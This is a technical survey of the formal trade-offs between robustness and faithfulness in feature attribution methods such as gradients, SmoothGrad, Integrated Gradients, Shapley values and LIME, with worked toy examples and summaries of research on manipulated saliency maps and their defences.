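# Formal Limits on How Robust and How Faithful Feature Attributions Can Be

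## What attributions are, and what robust and faithful mean

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. The model $f$ takes an input with $d$ features, such as the fields of a loan application or the pixels of a photograph, and returns one number, such as a credit score or a score for the class "dog". An attribution method takes the model and one input $x$ and returns a vector $\phi(f,x)$ with one number per feature, meant to show how much that feature contributed to the output. Engineers use these vectors to debug models, and auditors and applicants may use them to learn what a decision was based on.

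Users want an attribution vector to be robust, meaning that it changes little when something irrelevant changes, and faithful, meaning that it correctly describes how the model behaves. Both terms have several meanings in the literature, and a method can be faithful in one sense but not in another. Much of the mathematics of attribution concerns how far a single method can be both robust and faithful.

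### One small model, several attributions

The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses a two-feature model to show that methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. The model is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ and the input is $(1,1)$, so the output is 1.

The simplest attribution is the gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to each feature. The slope in $x_1$ is $x_2$ and the slope in $x_2$ is $x_1$, so the gradient at $(1,1)$ is $(1,1)$. Raising either feature by 0.01 from that point raises the output by 0.01.

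Integrated Gradients (IG) also needs a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of the features. For images, people often use a black picture. With baseline $(0,0)$, the straight line to the input consists of the points $(\alpha,\alpha)$ for $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Both slopes at such a point equal $\alpha$, and their average along the line is $1/2$. IG multiplies this average by the change in each feature from baseline to input, which is 1, so the attribution is $(1/2,1/2)$.

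The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, also gives $(1/2,1/2)$. The calculation starts at $(0,0)$ and switches the features to their actual values one at a time. If $x_1$ is switched first, the output stays at 0 until $x_2$ is switched, then jumps to 1, so $x_2$ gets all the credit. In the other order, $x_1$ gets all the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature $1/2$.

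If we move the IG baseline to $(1,0)$, the first feature no longer changes along the line, so its attribution is 0. The slope in $x_2$ is 1 all along the line, so the full attribution is $(0,1)$. The model, input and method are the same as before, but the comparison has changed from "why is the output 1 when both features could have been 0?" to "why is it 1 when $x_2$ could have been 0?"

### The methods in general form

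The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ depends only on how $f$ behaves near $x$, so it can miss a feature's effect on the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced IG, gives the example of $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$, a one-feature network whose output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, although the feature accounts for the whole difference from the output at $x=0$.

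Gradients of large networks also jitter. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, tracked the slopes for one pixel along a short line between two images that look the same to a human. The slopes changed significantly on the way, while the network went on classifying every image correctly. Their remedy was to average the gradient over random noise added to the input:

$$\mathrm{SmoothGrad}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\big],\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

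In practice, people average over a finite number of noisy copies, and Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in the pictures beyond 50. Some later writers average the absolute values of the slopes instead. The signed version is more convenient mathematically because, as Sarpong and Commey point out, under mild conditions it is exactly the gradient of a smoothed copy of the model, which is not true of the absolute version.

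For a baseline $x'$, IG is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha .$$

On the network that flattens out, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. IG multiplies the average slope, $1/2$, by the distance, 2, and so attributes 1 to the feature, which is the full change in the output.

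To define the Shapley value for a model one first needs a value function $v(S)$, the rule that fixes the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. The attribution to feature $i$ is then its average marginal contribution over all $d!$ orders $\pi$ of adding features,

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\big],$$

where $P_i^{\pi}$ contains the features that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. SHAP is the usual name for Shapley values applied to model outputs. The simplest value function sets absent features to their baseline values, as in the product example. The interventional one averages over baselines drawn from a distribution. The conditional one averages the model's output over data that agree with $x$ on the features in $S$. If two features always move together in the data, then inputs such as $(1,0)$ never occur, and the interventional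 rule still queries the model there. The conditional rule avoids this, but someone then has to estimate the conditional distributions.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, switches features off at random and records the model's output for each altered input. It then fits a linear regression to these outputs, giving more weight to inputs that resemble $x$, and uses the coefficients as the attributions. For the product, with "off" meaning 0, there are four possible inputs. If $(1,1)$ has weight 1, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ each have weight $1/2$, and $(0,0)$ has weight $1/4$, the best linear fit has coefficients $(2/3,2/3)$, which differ from the attributions the earlier methods give.

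### Completeness and linearity

Many of the theorems in this area start from two properties. An attribution is complete if its entries add up to the difference in output between input and baseline,

$$\sum_{i=1}^d\phi_i(f,x)=f(x)-f(x'),$$

with the average output in place of $f(x')$ when the baseline is a distribution. A method is linear if $\phi(af+bg,x)=a\,\phi(f,x)+b\,\phi(g,x)$ for any models $f,g$ and numbers $a,b$. Some theorems need this only for models that add up one-feature functions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) motivates linearity by models that average other models: the attribution of the average should be the average of the attributions. Completeness, on the same account, is what gives the size and sign of an attribution a meaning.

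| Method | Attribution of $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ | Complete | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $(1,1)$ | no | yes |
| SmoothGrad | $(1,1)$ | no | yes, in the signed version |
| IG, baseline $(0,0)$ | $(1/2,1/2)$ | yes | yes |
| IG, baseline $(1,0)$ | $(0,1)$ | yes | yes |
| Shapley value, baseline $(0,0)$ | $(1/2,1/2)$ | yes | yes |
| LIME, weights as in the example | $(2/3,2/3)$ | no | under conditions |

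LIME is not complete in the example, because its coefficients add up to $4/3$ while the output rose by 1. The variant KernelSHAP weights the altered inputs so that the regression coefficients are the Shapley values, which makes the regression complete. Sarpong and Commey list LIME as linear without qualification. This is true for plain least squares with the samples and weights fixed in advance, since the coefficients are then a fixed linear function of the model's outputs. But LIME commonly selects a few features to keep first, and linearity can then fail because the selection depends on the model.

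Two methods can both satisfy completeness and linearity and still give very different attributions. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, IG gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ sets the minimum along the whole line from the baseline to the input, while the Shapley value gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced IG, call the choice between the two somewhat subjective.

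### Why users want robustness

According to *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a review of how researchers define the properties of explanations, robustness matters mainly because users will assume that the explanation for one input holds for inputs that look similar, and may act wrongly if it does not. Two applicants with nearly the same file and the same result would also have grounds for complaint if the bank gave them different reasons.

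Common methods often fail to meet this expectation. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) searched for small changes to an input that alter the explanation as much as possible. In one case, a network gave "bull mastiff" a probability of 0.7308 for a photograph and 0.7307 for a nearly indistinguishable copy, yet the two gradient maps looked remarkably different. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou constructed tiny input changes that alter the explanation but not the prediction. An attacker can exploit this, and Subhash and colleagues give the example of a medical scan whose altered explanation draws attention away from a tumour.

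Still, an explanation sometimes should change abruptly. *ExSum* (2022) describes a decision tree that splits on its second feature at the root. Two inputs that differ only in that feature, with values of 2.99 and 3.01, go down different branches, where the tree may use entirely different features. A correct explanation has to reflect this difference. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola partly agree. They consider an exact trace of what influenced the output, including artefacts, reasonable for debugging. For someone who wants to understand both the model and the phenomenon it models, they would ask for explanations even more stable than the model itself. This disagreement is about the purpose of an explanation, so a definition of robustness cannot settle it.

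### What "robust" can mean

Most definitions fix the model and move the input. The weakest is continuity: $\phi(f,y)$ approaches $\phi(f,x)$ as $y$ approaches $x$. It puts no limit on how fast the attribution may change. A finite Lipschitz constant does. This constant is the largest value of

$$\frac{\|\phi(f,y)-\phi(f,x)\|}{\|y-x\|},$$

taken over all pairs of inputs for the global version and over the inputs $y$ near a given $x$ for the local version, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola prefer because nobody expects distant inputs to share an explanation. An attribution that behaves like $\sqrt{|x|}$ near zero is continuous there and has no finite Lipschitz constant.

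Max-sensitivity drops the division. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as the largest change in the attribution over all inputs within a fixed distance $r$ of $x$:

$$\max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\|\phi(f,y)-\phi(f,x)\| .$$

Max-sensitivity is never more than $r$ times the local Lipschitz constant over the same region. For the product model, the gradient at $(a,b)$ is $(b,a)$, so two gradients are as far apart as their inputs. The Lipschitz constant is therefore 1 and the max-sensitivity is $r$.

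The measures give different results for $\max(0,x)$, the building block of many neural networks (a ReLU). Its gradient is 0 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, so continuity fails at zero. At $x=0.1$, the nearest input with the other slope is 0.1 away, so the ratio reaches 10. At $x=0.001$ it reaches 1000, and no finite constant bounds it for every input. The max-sensitivity is never more than 1. Yeh and colleagues consider it an advantage that max-sensitivity stays finite whenever the attributions are bounded and that random sampling can estimate it. However, a small max-sensitivity does not rule out sudden jumps inside the radius.

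Other definitions hold the input fixed and change the model. At a minimum, two networks that compute the same function should get the same attributions, even if their internal structure differs. Sundararajan and colleagues require this of every method, and LIME and the Shapley value satisfy it because they use only the model's outputs. Insensitivity to changes in the model is a stronger requirement, under which a small change in the function should change the attribution only a little. More insensitivity is not always better. Subhash and colleagues describe a test by Adebayo and colleagues that replaces a network's trained weights with random ones. The attribution should then change a great deal, because one that stays the same cannot be explaining what the network learned.

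Training is random, as Sarpong and Commey note, so a second run may produce an equally accurate model that computes a different function. An attribution has retraining stability if the ranking of the features stays the same across such models, even if the scores vary.

### What "faithful" can mean

Under the strictest local definition, an attribution is faithful if it matches the gradient at $x$. A looser definition, local fidelity, requires the attribution to agree with the model's behaviour in a stated neighbourhood, so the product of the attribution and a change in the input should be close to the resulting change in output. Yeh and colleagues define infidelity as the mean squared difference between the two. A third definition, completeness, requires the attributions to sum to the difference between the model's output at $x$ and its output at the baseline, but does not test how the output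 responds to small changes in the input.

These readings give different results for the product model. Lowering $x_1$ from 1 to 0.9 reduces the output by 0.1. The gradient $(1,1)$ predicts this exactly, while the IG vector $(1/2,1/2)$, read as a pair of slopes, predicts half of it. Setting both features to 0 reduces the output by 1, which IG predicts exactly, while the gradient predicts a fall of 2. IG's entries are designed as shares of a total, not as slopes, and Yeh and colleagues warn for this reason that the two types of attribution should be compared separately. Users do not always make this distinction, and a loan applicant who sees a large number beside "income" will probably conclude that a higher income would help.

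That applicant needs a fourth kind of fidelity, called recourse sensitivity. An attribution is recourse sensitive if it points towards a change the user can make that achieves the outcome they want, whenever such a change exists. Suppose the applicant scores 1 under the product model, needs 1.2, and can move the features by a total distance of 0.25 in any direction. Following the gradient $(1,1)$ for that distance gives a score of about 1.38, and following the IG vector $(0,1)$ gives 1.25. Both scores exceed 1.2, though only the gradient matches the slopes. Recourse sensitivity therefore puts little constraint on the size of the numbers but a strict one on their direction, since an applicant who follows an attribution that points the wrong way makes a change that doesn't help.

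### The constant attribution

Robustness alone is trivial to achieve. A method that returns the same vector, say $(0,0)$, for every model and every input is continuous, has a Lipschitz constant and max-sensitivity of 0, and gives the same output after an attack or retraining. Yeh and colleagues observe that such a constant explanation is the best possible by any measure of sensitivity, and call it vacuous. For the product at $(1,1)$, it misses both slopes, leaves the entire output of 1 unexplained, and gives the applicant no direction to move in. A robustness score is therefore not enough to justify choosing a method. The question is how much fidelity a method can have with a given kind and amount of robustness.

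## How much local error a limit on change forces

For a fixed model, limiting how fast an attribution can change with the input puts a lower bound on its error, by the triangle inequality. The error at an input is the distance between the attribution and the gradient there.

### A bound from two inputs

Write $e(x)=\|\phi(f,x)-\nabla f(x)\|$ for the error at $x$, and suppose the attribution has Lipschitz constant $L$. One can get from $\nabla f(x)$ to $\nabla f(y)$ by going first to the attribution at $x$, then to the attribution at $y$, and then to the gradient at $y$. This detour is at least as long as the direct route, so

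$$\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(y)\|\;\le\; e(x)+L\|x-y\|+e(y).$$

The larger of the two errors is at least half their sum, which gives

$$\max\{e(x),e(y)\}\;\ge\;\tfrac12\big(\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(y)\|-L\|x-y\|\big).$$

The derivation does not depend on how the method works, and it does not assume completeness or linearity. It also holds if the gradient is replaced with any other target.

The gradient of the product model $x_1x_2$ has Lipschitz constant 1, so a limit of $L\ge 1$ forces no error. Suppose instead that $L=1/2$ and inputs lie within a distance $R$ of the origin. Two inputs at opposite ends of this disc are $2R$ apart, and so are their gradients. Their attributions can differ by at most $R$, so at least one has an error of $R/2$ or more. Half the gradient, $(x_2/2,x_1/2)$, has Lipschitz constant $1/2$ and a worst error of exactly $R/2$, which is therefore the smallest possible.

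Approximation theorists have long had a version of this bound for functions with a single real output. In *Composite Bernstein Cubature*, Acu and Gonska (2015) quote a lemma about approximating a continuous function by Lipschitz ones. It gives the smallest possible sum of the worst error and a multiple of the Lipschitz constant, in terms of how much the original function changes over a given distance. For a model with one feature, the lemma implies that the bound is exact on a closed interval where the gradient is continuous. This means that some attribution with constant $L$ has a worst error equal to the largest bound given by any pair of inputs.

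With several features, the bound can be lower than the smallest achievable error. Suppose $L=0$, so the attribution must be constant, and the model has three gradients at distance 1 from one another. Each pair forces an error of at least $1/2$, but the best constant vector is the centre of the triangle they form, about 0.58 from each corner.

### At a ReLU kink

For $f(x)=\max(0,x)$, the gradients at $-t$ and $t$ are 0 and 1, so the bound is $\tfrac12-Lt$, which tends to $1/2$ as $t$ shrinks, for any finite $L$. Continuity alone is enough to force this error. A continuous attribution has a single value $a$ at the kink, so its error is close to $|a|$ just to the left and close to $|1-a|$ just to the right, and one of these is at least $1/2$. Software has to assign a slope to the kink itself, and if that slope is 0 or 1, an error of at least $1/2$ occurs at the kink or arbitrarily close to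 it.

Маслюченко and Мельник (2014), in *Про рiвномiрне вiдхилення вiд простору неперервних функцiй*, proved in general that, for functions with one real output, the distance to the nearest continuous function is half the largest jump, and that some continuous function attains this distance. For the ReLU, the constant attribution $1/2$ attains it. Allowing a larger Lipschitz constant therefore does not reduce the worst error at a kink.

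Raising the limit $L$ narrows the region where the error occurs. A ramp that climbs from 0 at $-1/(2L)$ to 1 at $1/(2L)$ has an error of $\tfrac12-Lt$ at the two inputs a distance $t$ from the kink, which is the least the bound allows for that pair. Outside the ramp it is exact. The affected region extends 0.1 to each side of the kink when $L=5$ and 0.005 when $L=100$.

### A model with ripples

The gradient of $f(x)=\sin(10x)$ is $10\cos(10x)$, which has no jumps but changes at a rate of up to 100. Averaging a cosine over Gaussian noise leaves a smaller cosine, and SmoothGrad gives

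$$\mathbb E\big[10\cos(10(x+\varepsilon))\big]=e^{-50\sigma^2}\cdot 10\cos(10x).$$

With $\sigma=0.1$ the factor is 0.607. The Lipschitz constant falls from 100 to about 60.7, and at the peaks the attribution is 6.07 where the gradient is 10, an error of 3.93. (This counts SmoothGrad as an estimate of the model's own gradient. As an account of the noise-averaged model it has no error.)

The limit of $L=60.7$ makes at least 2.38 of that error unavoidable. Over a distance $h$ of up to half a period, the gradient changes most between two inputs placed symmetrically around one of its zeros, where it changes by $20\sin(5h)$. The lower bound on the error is therefore $10\sin(5h)-Lh/2$, which is largest at $h\approx0.184$, where it equals $7.95-5.57=2.38$.

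A zigzag attains this. Its straight lines have slopes of $\pm60.7$ and cross zero wherever the gradient does. Its corners reach 9.53, close to the gradient's peak of 10, and its largest error, between the zeros and the peaks, is 2.38. SmoothGrad's worst error is about two-thirds larger than it needs to be at that level of robustness, because SmoothGrad shrinks the whole curve, including the peaks, where the gradient hardly changes and a robust attribution could follow it closely.

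| Noise $\sigma$ | Lipschitz constant of SmoothGrad | Its worst error | Least worst error for that constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 88.2 | 1.18 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 60.7 | 3.93 | 2.38 |
| 0.3 | 1.11 | 9.89 | 9.83 |

At $\sigma=0.3$ SmoothGrad is close to the best possible, but only because its worst error is already close to 10, the worst error of returning 0 everywhere.

The zigzag is a special case of a recipe that works for any one-feature model with a bounded gradient. Let $E$ be the largest value of the two-input bound over all pairs, and set

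$$\phi(x)=E+\inf_y\big[f'(y)+L|x-y|\big].$$

The textbook-style *Notes on metrics, measures, and dimensions* shows that the infimum has Lipschitz constant at most $L$ and never exceeds $f'(x)$. By the definition of $E$, it also never falls more than $2E$ below $f'(x)$. Adding $E$ to the infimum therefore gives an attribution whose error is at most $E$ everywhere. This attribution may differ from the zigzag, since several attributions can have the same worst error. The construction is of no practical use for a large network because it needs the gradient at every input, while SmoothGrad needs only a handful of samples.

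### What sets the exchange rate

The gradients of $\sin(10x)$ and $10\sin(x)$ both have a maximum size of 10, but the first changes at a rate of up to 100 and the second at a rate of up to 10. A Lipschitz limit of 60.7 on the attribution forces an error of 2.38 for the first model and none for the second. SmoothGrad with noise 0.1 has a worst error of 3.93 on the first and 0.05 on the second. The error that a limit on change forces therefore depends on how fast the gradient changes and how far it moves before reversing. A gradient that oscillates very quickly between 0.9 and 1.1 never forces an error above 0.1, because a constant attribution of 1 is always within 0.1 of it.

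The error that smoothing introduces also has an upper bound. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) bounds the distance between the plain gradient and its smoothed version by the product of the noise level, the square root of the number of features, and a limit, computed from the network's layers, on how fast the gradient can change. For the sine, curvature times noise is $100\times0.1=10$, while the actual error is 3.93. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the square root alone is about 388, so the bound is likely to be very loose.

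The sine is also a counterexample to a published guarantee. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) states that SmoothGrad's Lipschitz constant is at most the largest gradient norm divided by $2\sigma$. For $\sin(10x)$ with $\sigma=0.1$, this bound is 50, but the true constant is 60.7. Replacing the factor $1/2$ with $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ corrects the bound, which becomes 79.8 here. No smaller factor works in general, because the model $|x|$ attains the corrected bound. The corrected bound still decreases with more noise and does not depend on the number of features.

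### Curvature and manipulated explanations

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed how far an attacker can change an explanation when the gradient turns rapidly. They adjusted the pixels of a photograph, such as one of a dog, by gradient descent to bring its explanation close to a target, such as the map for a picture of a cat, while holding the network's output nearly constant. This descent relies on the network's second derivative, which is zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network. They therefore ran it on a copy of the network with softplus units, $\frac1\beta\ln(1+e^{\beta x})$, a rounded version of the ReLU that approaches it as $\beta$ grows, and tested the finished image on the original network.

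They ran the attack on VGG-16, a standard image classifier of the time, using 100 images for each of six explanation methods, including IG. The resulting explanations closely resembled their targets. No classification changed, the median change in the output was on the order of $10^{-3}$, and the changes to the images were hardly visible. Attacks on three other architectures gave similar results.

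Their explanation is geometric. Inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. If an attacker can swing the gradient round with a tiny step along the surface, the surface must bend sharply. Writing $n$ for the gradient scaled to length 1, they proved that for two inputs $p$ and $p_0$ in a small region of the same surface,

$$\|n(p)-n(p_0)\|\;\le\;|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,p_0)\;\le\;\beta C\,d(p,p_0).$$

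Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature of the surface in that region, $d$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface, and $C$ depends on the network's weights.

The product model illustrates the first inequality. The inputs with output 1 form the hyperbola $x_1x_2=1$, whose curvature at $(1,1)$ is $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$. Moving a distance of 0.1 along the curve from that point turns the gradient by about 0.07 radians, or 4 degrees.

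The proof starts from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. In a softplus network its size is at most $\beta$ times a constant that depends on the weights, because $\beta$ controls how sharply each unit bends. The curvature along the surface is the Hessian divided by the length of the gradient, so the proof assumes that this length stays above some positive number. Otherwise, a short gradient could change direction sharply even where the model is nearly flat. The last step adds up how much the gradient turns along the path. The bound becomes infinite as $\beta$ grows because the network approaches a ReLU network, whose gradient can jump at a kink. The bound also depends on the length of the path, which can be large even between nearby inputs if the surface is folded.

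The theorem covers only the gradient's direction, and only inputs with equal outputs. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, removed both restrictions. If the Hessian's norm never exceeds $H^*$, the gradient itself changes by at most $H^*$ times the length of any path between the two inputs. This fits the two-input bound, since only a Lipschitz limit below $H^*$ can force an error.

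Wang and Kong (2023), in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, give a local version that takes less computation. They treat the attribution as locally linear and multiply the largest singular value of the Hessian at $x$ by the attack radius. The bound held in over 10 million attacks, but the linearity assumption fails at a kink. For $\max(0,x)$ at $x=0.1$, the Hessian is 0, yet a step of 0.2 to the left changes the gradient by 1. Wang and Kong avoid zero Hessians by using softplus units instead, so their bound applies to the smoothed network.

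### Whether a smoothed model still explains the original

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues proposed the same swap as a defence. The deployed classifier keeps its ReLUs, and a softplus copy with $\beta$ around 1 produces the explanation. Lowering $\beta$ on a manipulated image brought back the original explanation. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed explanation succeeded much less often than attacks on the unsmoothed one. The method needs a single pass through the network, while SmoothGrad needs 10 to 50. For a network with one ReLU, they proved that the softplus explanation is the same as SmoothGrad's, up to the exact shape of the noise. For deeper networks, they report only that the two methods' explanations look similar.

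However, these experiments measured robustness, and even a single unit shows the loss of fidelity. The slope of softplus is $1/(1+e^{-\beta x})$. It changes at a rate of at most $\beta/4$ and equals $1/2$ at the kink, so its largest error is the unavoidable $1/2$. At a distance of 1 from the kink, the error is below 0.0001 with $\beta=10$ but 0.27 with $\beta=1$. The outputs also differ by up to $\ln 2/\beta$, which is 0.69 for $\beta=1$, and these differences compound in a deep network. In the supplement to the 2019 paper, the gradient maps came to resemble those of other explanation methods at small $\beta$, which is a hint of this.

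The copy's explanations could be wrong even if its outputs matched the original's almost perfectly. Adding $0.01\sin(100x)$ to a model changes its output by at most 0.01 but its gradient by as much as 1. Ignoring such ripples is reasonable when they don't affect the decision, but image classifiers sometimes rely on fine detail, and then the smoothing removes what an auditor is looking for. For example, with noise 0.3, SmoothGrad returns almost the same attribution for $\sin(10x)$ as for a model that ignores its input.

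Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, define an explanation gap as the squared difference between the gradients of the original and smoothed models, summed over the data. The smoothed model usually exists only implicitly, so they estimate the gap from the change in how much fine detail the explanation contains. This estimate is crude, since two maps can contain equal amounts of detail and still highlight different pixels. On a small ReLU network trained to recognise ten types of object, the plain gradient scored 0.390 for detail and SmoothGrad 0.286, an estimated gap of 0.104. When they trained the network with softplus units from the start, the plain gradient scored 0.202, lower than SmoothGrad on the ReLU network, and the gap was exactly zero because the explanation was the gradient of the model in use.

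This suggests smoothing the model instead of the explanation. Tan and Tian (2023) proved in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* that an explanation's robustness depends on the model's, so a robust model gives robust explanations without a loss of faithfulness. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues tried three ways of training such a model: softplus units, a penalty on the Hessian, and weight decay, which keeps the weights small. All three made explanations more stable under noise, and combining them worked best. Weight decay helps even in ReLU networks. It cannot remove the kinks, but smaller weights make the jumps in the gradient smaller, which reduces the error forced on a continuous attribution to half of a smaller jump.

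A smoother model computes a different function, which may be less accurate or slower to train. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, say that training with an explicit curvature penalty takes about four times as long as ordinary training. They propose raising the learning rate instead, and prove that this lowers the expected curvature with respect to the input under idealised conditions, including a smooth loss and training close to convergence. In their experiments, it made gradient attributions more robust with almost no extra computation. They doubt that changing the activation function helps vision transformers much, since these already use a smooth one, GELU.

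Raising the learning rate steadies the gradients, but it can make explanations based on a transformer's attention weights less stable. These weights are the shares in which the transformer draws on different parts of the input, and they sum to 1. An attacker can move them further when the network can concentrate them on a few parts, and higher learning rates make such concentration easier.

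## Fidelity depends on the neighbourhood chosen

If fidelity means matching the gradient at a single input, no attribution can be more faithful than the gradient, and smoothing can only reduce fidelity. But users often ask about larger changes, such as removing a feature or blanking out half of a photograph. A smoothed attribution can be more accurate than the gradient over changes of that size, and smoothing then improves both robustness and fidelity.

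### Infidelity and the attribution that minimises it

Yeh and colleagues leave the choice of changes to the user, who picks a probability distribution for a random vector $I$, the perturbation to subtract from the input. The infidelity of an attribution is then

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi,f,x)=\mathbb E_I\Big[\big(I^\top\phi(f,x)-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big].$$

The product $I^\top\phi$ is the fall in output that the attribution predicts, and $f(x)-f(x-I)$, or $\Delta_I$ for short, is the fall that occurs.

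Finding the attribution with the least infidelity is a least-squares problem. Setting the derivative with respect to $\phi$ to zero gives $\mathbb E[I(I^\top\phi-\Delta_I)]=0$, and hence

$$\phi^*=\big(\mathbb E[II^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb E[I\,\Delta_I].$$

The matrix has an inverse only if the perturbations cover every direction. Expanding the square shows how much worse any other attribution does:

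$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi)=\mathrm{INFD}(\phi^*)+(\phi-\phi^*)^\top\,\mathbb E[II^\top]\,(\phi-\phi^*).$$

The fall $\Delta_I$ equals $I^\top$ times the average gradient along the line from $x-I$ to $x$, so the minimiser $\phi^*$ is a weighted average of these average gradients, with the matrices $II^\top$ as weights. Yeh and colleagues therefore describe it as a cross between IG and SmoothGrad.

### Different perturbations give different methods

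Many familiar methods minimise infidelity for some distribution of $I$. If $I$ changes one randomly chosen feature by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the best entry for feature $i$ is the change in output divided by $\varepsilon$. This tends to the slope as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so the minimiser approaches the gradient. If $I$ removes one randomly chosen feature completely, the minimiser gives the effect of each removal, which is the occlusion method.

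Suppose $I$ is always the full difference between the input and a baseline. An attribution then has zero infidelity exactly when $I^\top\phi=f(x)-f(x')$, which means the products $I_i\phi_i$ satisfy completeness. This is one equation for $d$ unknowns, so many attributions satisfy it. IG does if the attribution it gives each feature is divided by that feature's change from the baseline.

The Shapley value comes from removing random groups of features, where a group of $m$ out of $d$ has a weight proportional to

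$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{m}\,m\,(d-m)}.$$

This weight is infinite when $m=d$, so the fit must be exact when all the features are removed. This is the completeness condition again. The other groups determine how the total is split among the features.

The product model $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, with baseline $(0,0)$, shows the methods turning into one another. Removing either feature, or both, lowers the output by 1. Give each single removal a weight of 1 and the joint removal a weight of $w$. By symmetry both entries of the best attribution are equal, and the least-squares formula gives

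$$\phi_1^*=\phi_2^*=\frac{1+w}{1+2w}.$$

When $w=0$, the attribution is $(1,1)$, which equals both the occlusion attribution and the gradient. When $w=1$, it is $(2/3,2/3)$, and as $w$ grows it approaches the Shapley value, $(1/2,1/2)$.

| Attribution at $(1,1)$ | Infidelity, Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.1$ | Infidelity, one feature removed at random | Infidelity, both features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
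| Gradient, $(1,1)$ | 0.0001 | 0 | 1 |
| Compromise, $(2/3,2/3)$ | 0.0023 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Shapley value, $(1/2,1/2)$ | 0.0051 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Constant, $(0,0)$ | 0.0201 | 1 | 1 |

The gradient is the best of these under noise and ties for worst when both features are removed. Scores cannot be compared across columns, because small perturbations cause small errors. Even the constant attribution, which explains nothing, scores only 0.0201 under noise. An infidelity score therefore means little unless the perturbation is reported with it.

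### SmoothGrad is exact for an averaged model

Write $f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb E[f(x+\varepsilon)]$ for the model's average output under Gaussian noise. If $p$ is the density of the noise, this average is $\int f(z)\,p(z-x)\,dz$, where $x$ appears only inside $p$. Differentiating $p$ and then integrating by parts gives

$$\nabla f_\sigma(x)=\frac1{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E[\varepsilon f(x+\varepsilon)]=\mathbb E[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)],$$

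and the last expression is SmoothGrad. Kinks do no harm here, so the result covers ReLU networks. Jumps in the output do. A step from 0 to 1 has slope 0 on both sides, so SmoothGrad returns 0 everywhere, although the averaged model rises smoothly. For a decision tree, then, SmoothGrad explains neither the tree nor its average.

SmoothGrad also has the lowest infidelity under Gaussian perturbations of the same size. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) fit a linear function to the model's outputs at noisy copies of the input. They use the identity above to show that the best coefficients are SmoothGrad's. Infidelity subtracts the constant $f(x)$ from those outputs, but this doesn't change the best coefficients because the noise averages to zero.

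For $\sin(10x)$ at $x=0$, where the gradient peaks at 10, we can compute everything exactly. *FRInGe* (2026) uses the narrower perturbation in the table, $\sigma=0.02$, and estimates infidelity from 50 such perturbations per image.

| Attribution | Value at 0 | Lipschitz constant | Distance from gradient at 0 | Infidelity, noise 0.02 | Infidelity, noise 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0.00003 | 0.22 |
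| SmoothGrad, $\sigma=0.1$ | 6.07 | 60.7 | 3.93 | 0.0056 | 0.06 |
| SmoothGrad, $\sigma=0.3$ | 0.11 | 1.11 | 9.89 | 0.038 | 0.42 |

Under the narrow perturbation, fidelity falls with each increase in robustness. Under the wide one, SmoothGrad with noise 0.1 is both more robust and more faithful than the gradient, while noise 0.3 is more robust still but has the worst infidelity in the column. This is consistent with the two-input bound, which holds for any target. The target has changed from the model's gradient to the gradient of the model's average over a neighbourhood, which varies more slowly.

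### When an attribution changes too fast

The two-input bound forces an error on attributions that change too slowly to follow the gradient. Yeh and colleagues prove a converse of sorts, for attributions that change much faster than the model's output. Let $A$ be the largest expected change in the prediction $I^\top\phi$ as the input moves by up to $r$ from $x$. Let $B$ be the largest expected change in the output over the same moves, and $B'$ the same quantity for moves around the perturbed input $x-I$. Then

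$$\max_{\|u\|\le r}\mathrm{INFD}(\phi,f,x+u)\;\ge\;\Big(\frac{A-B-B'}{2}\Big)^2 .$$

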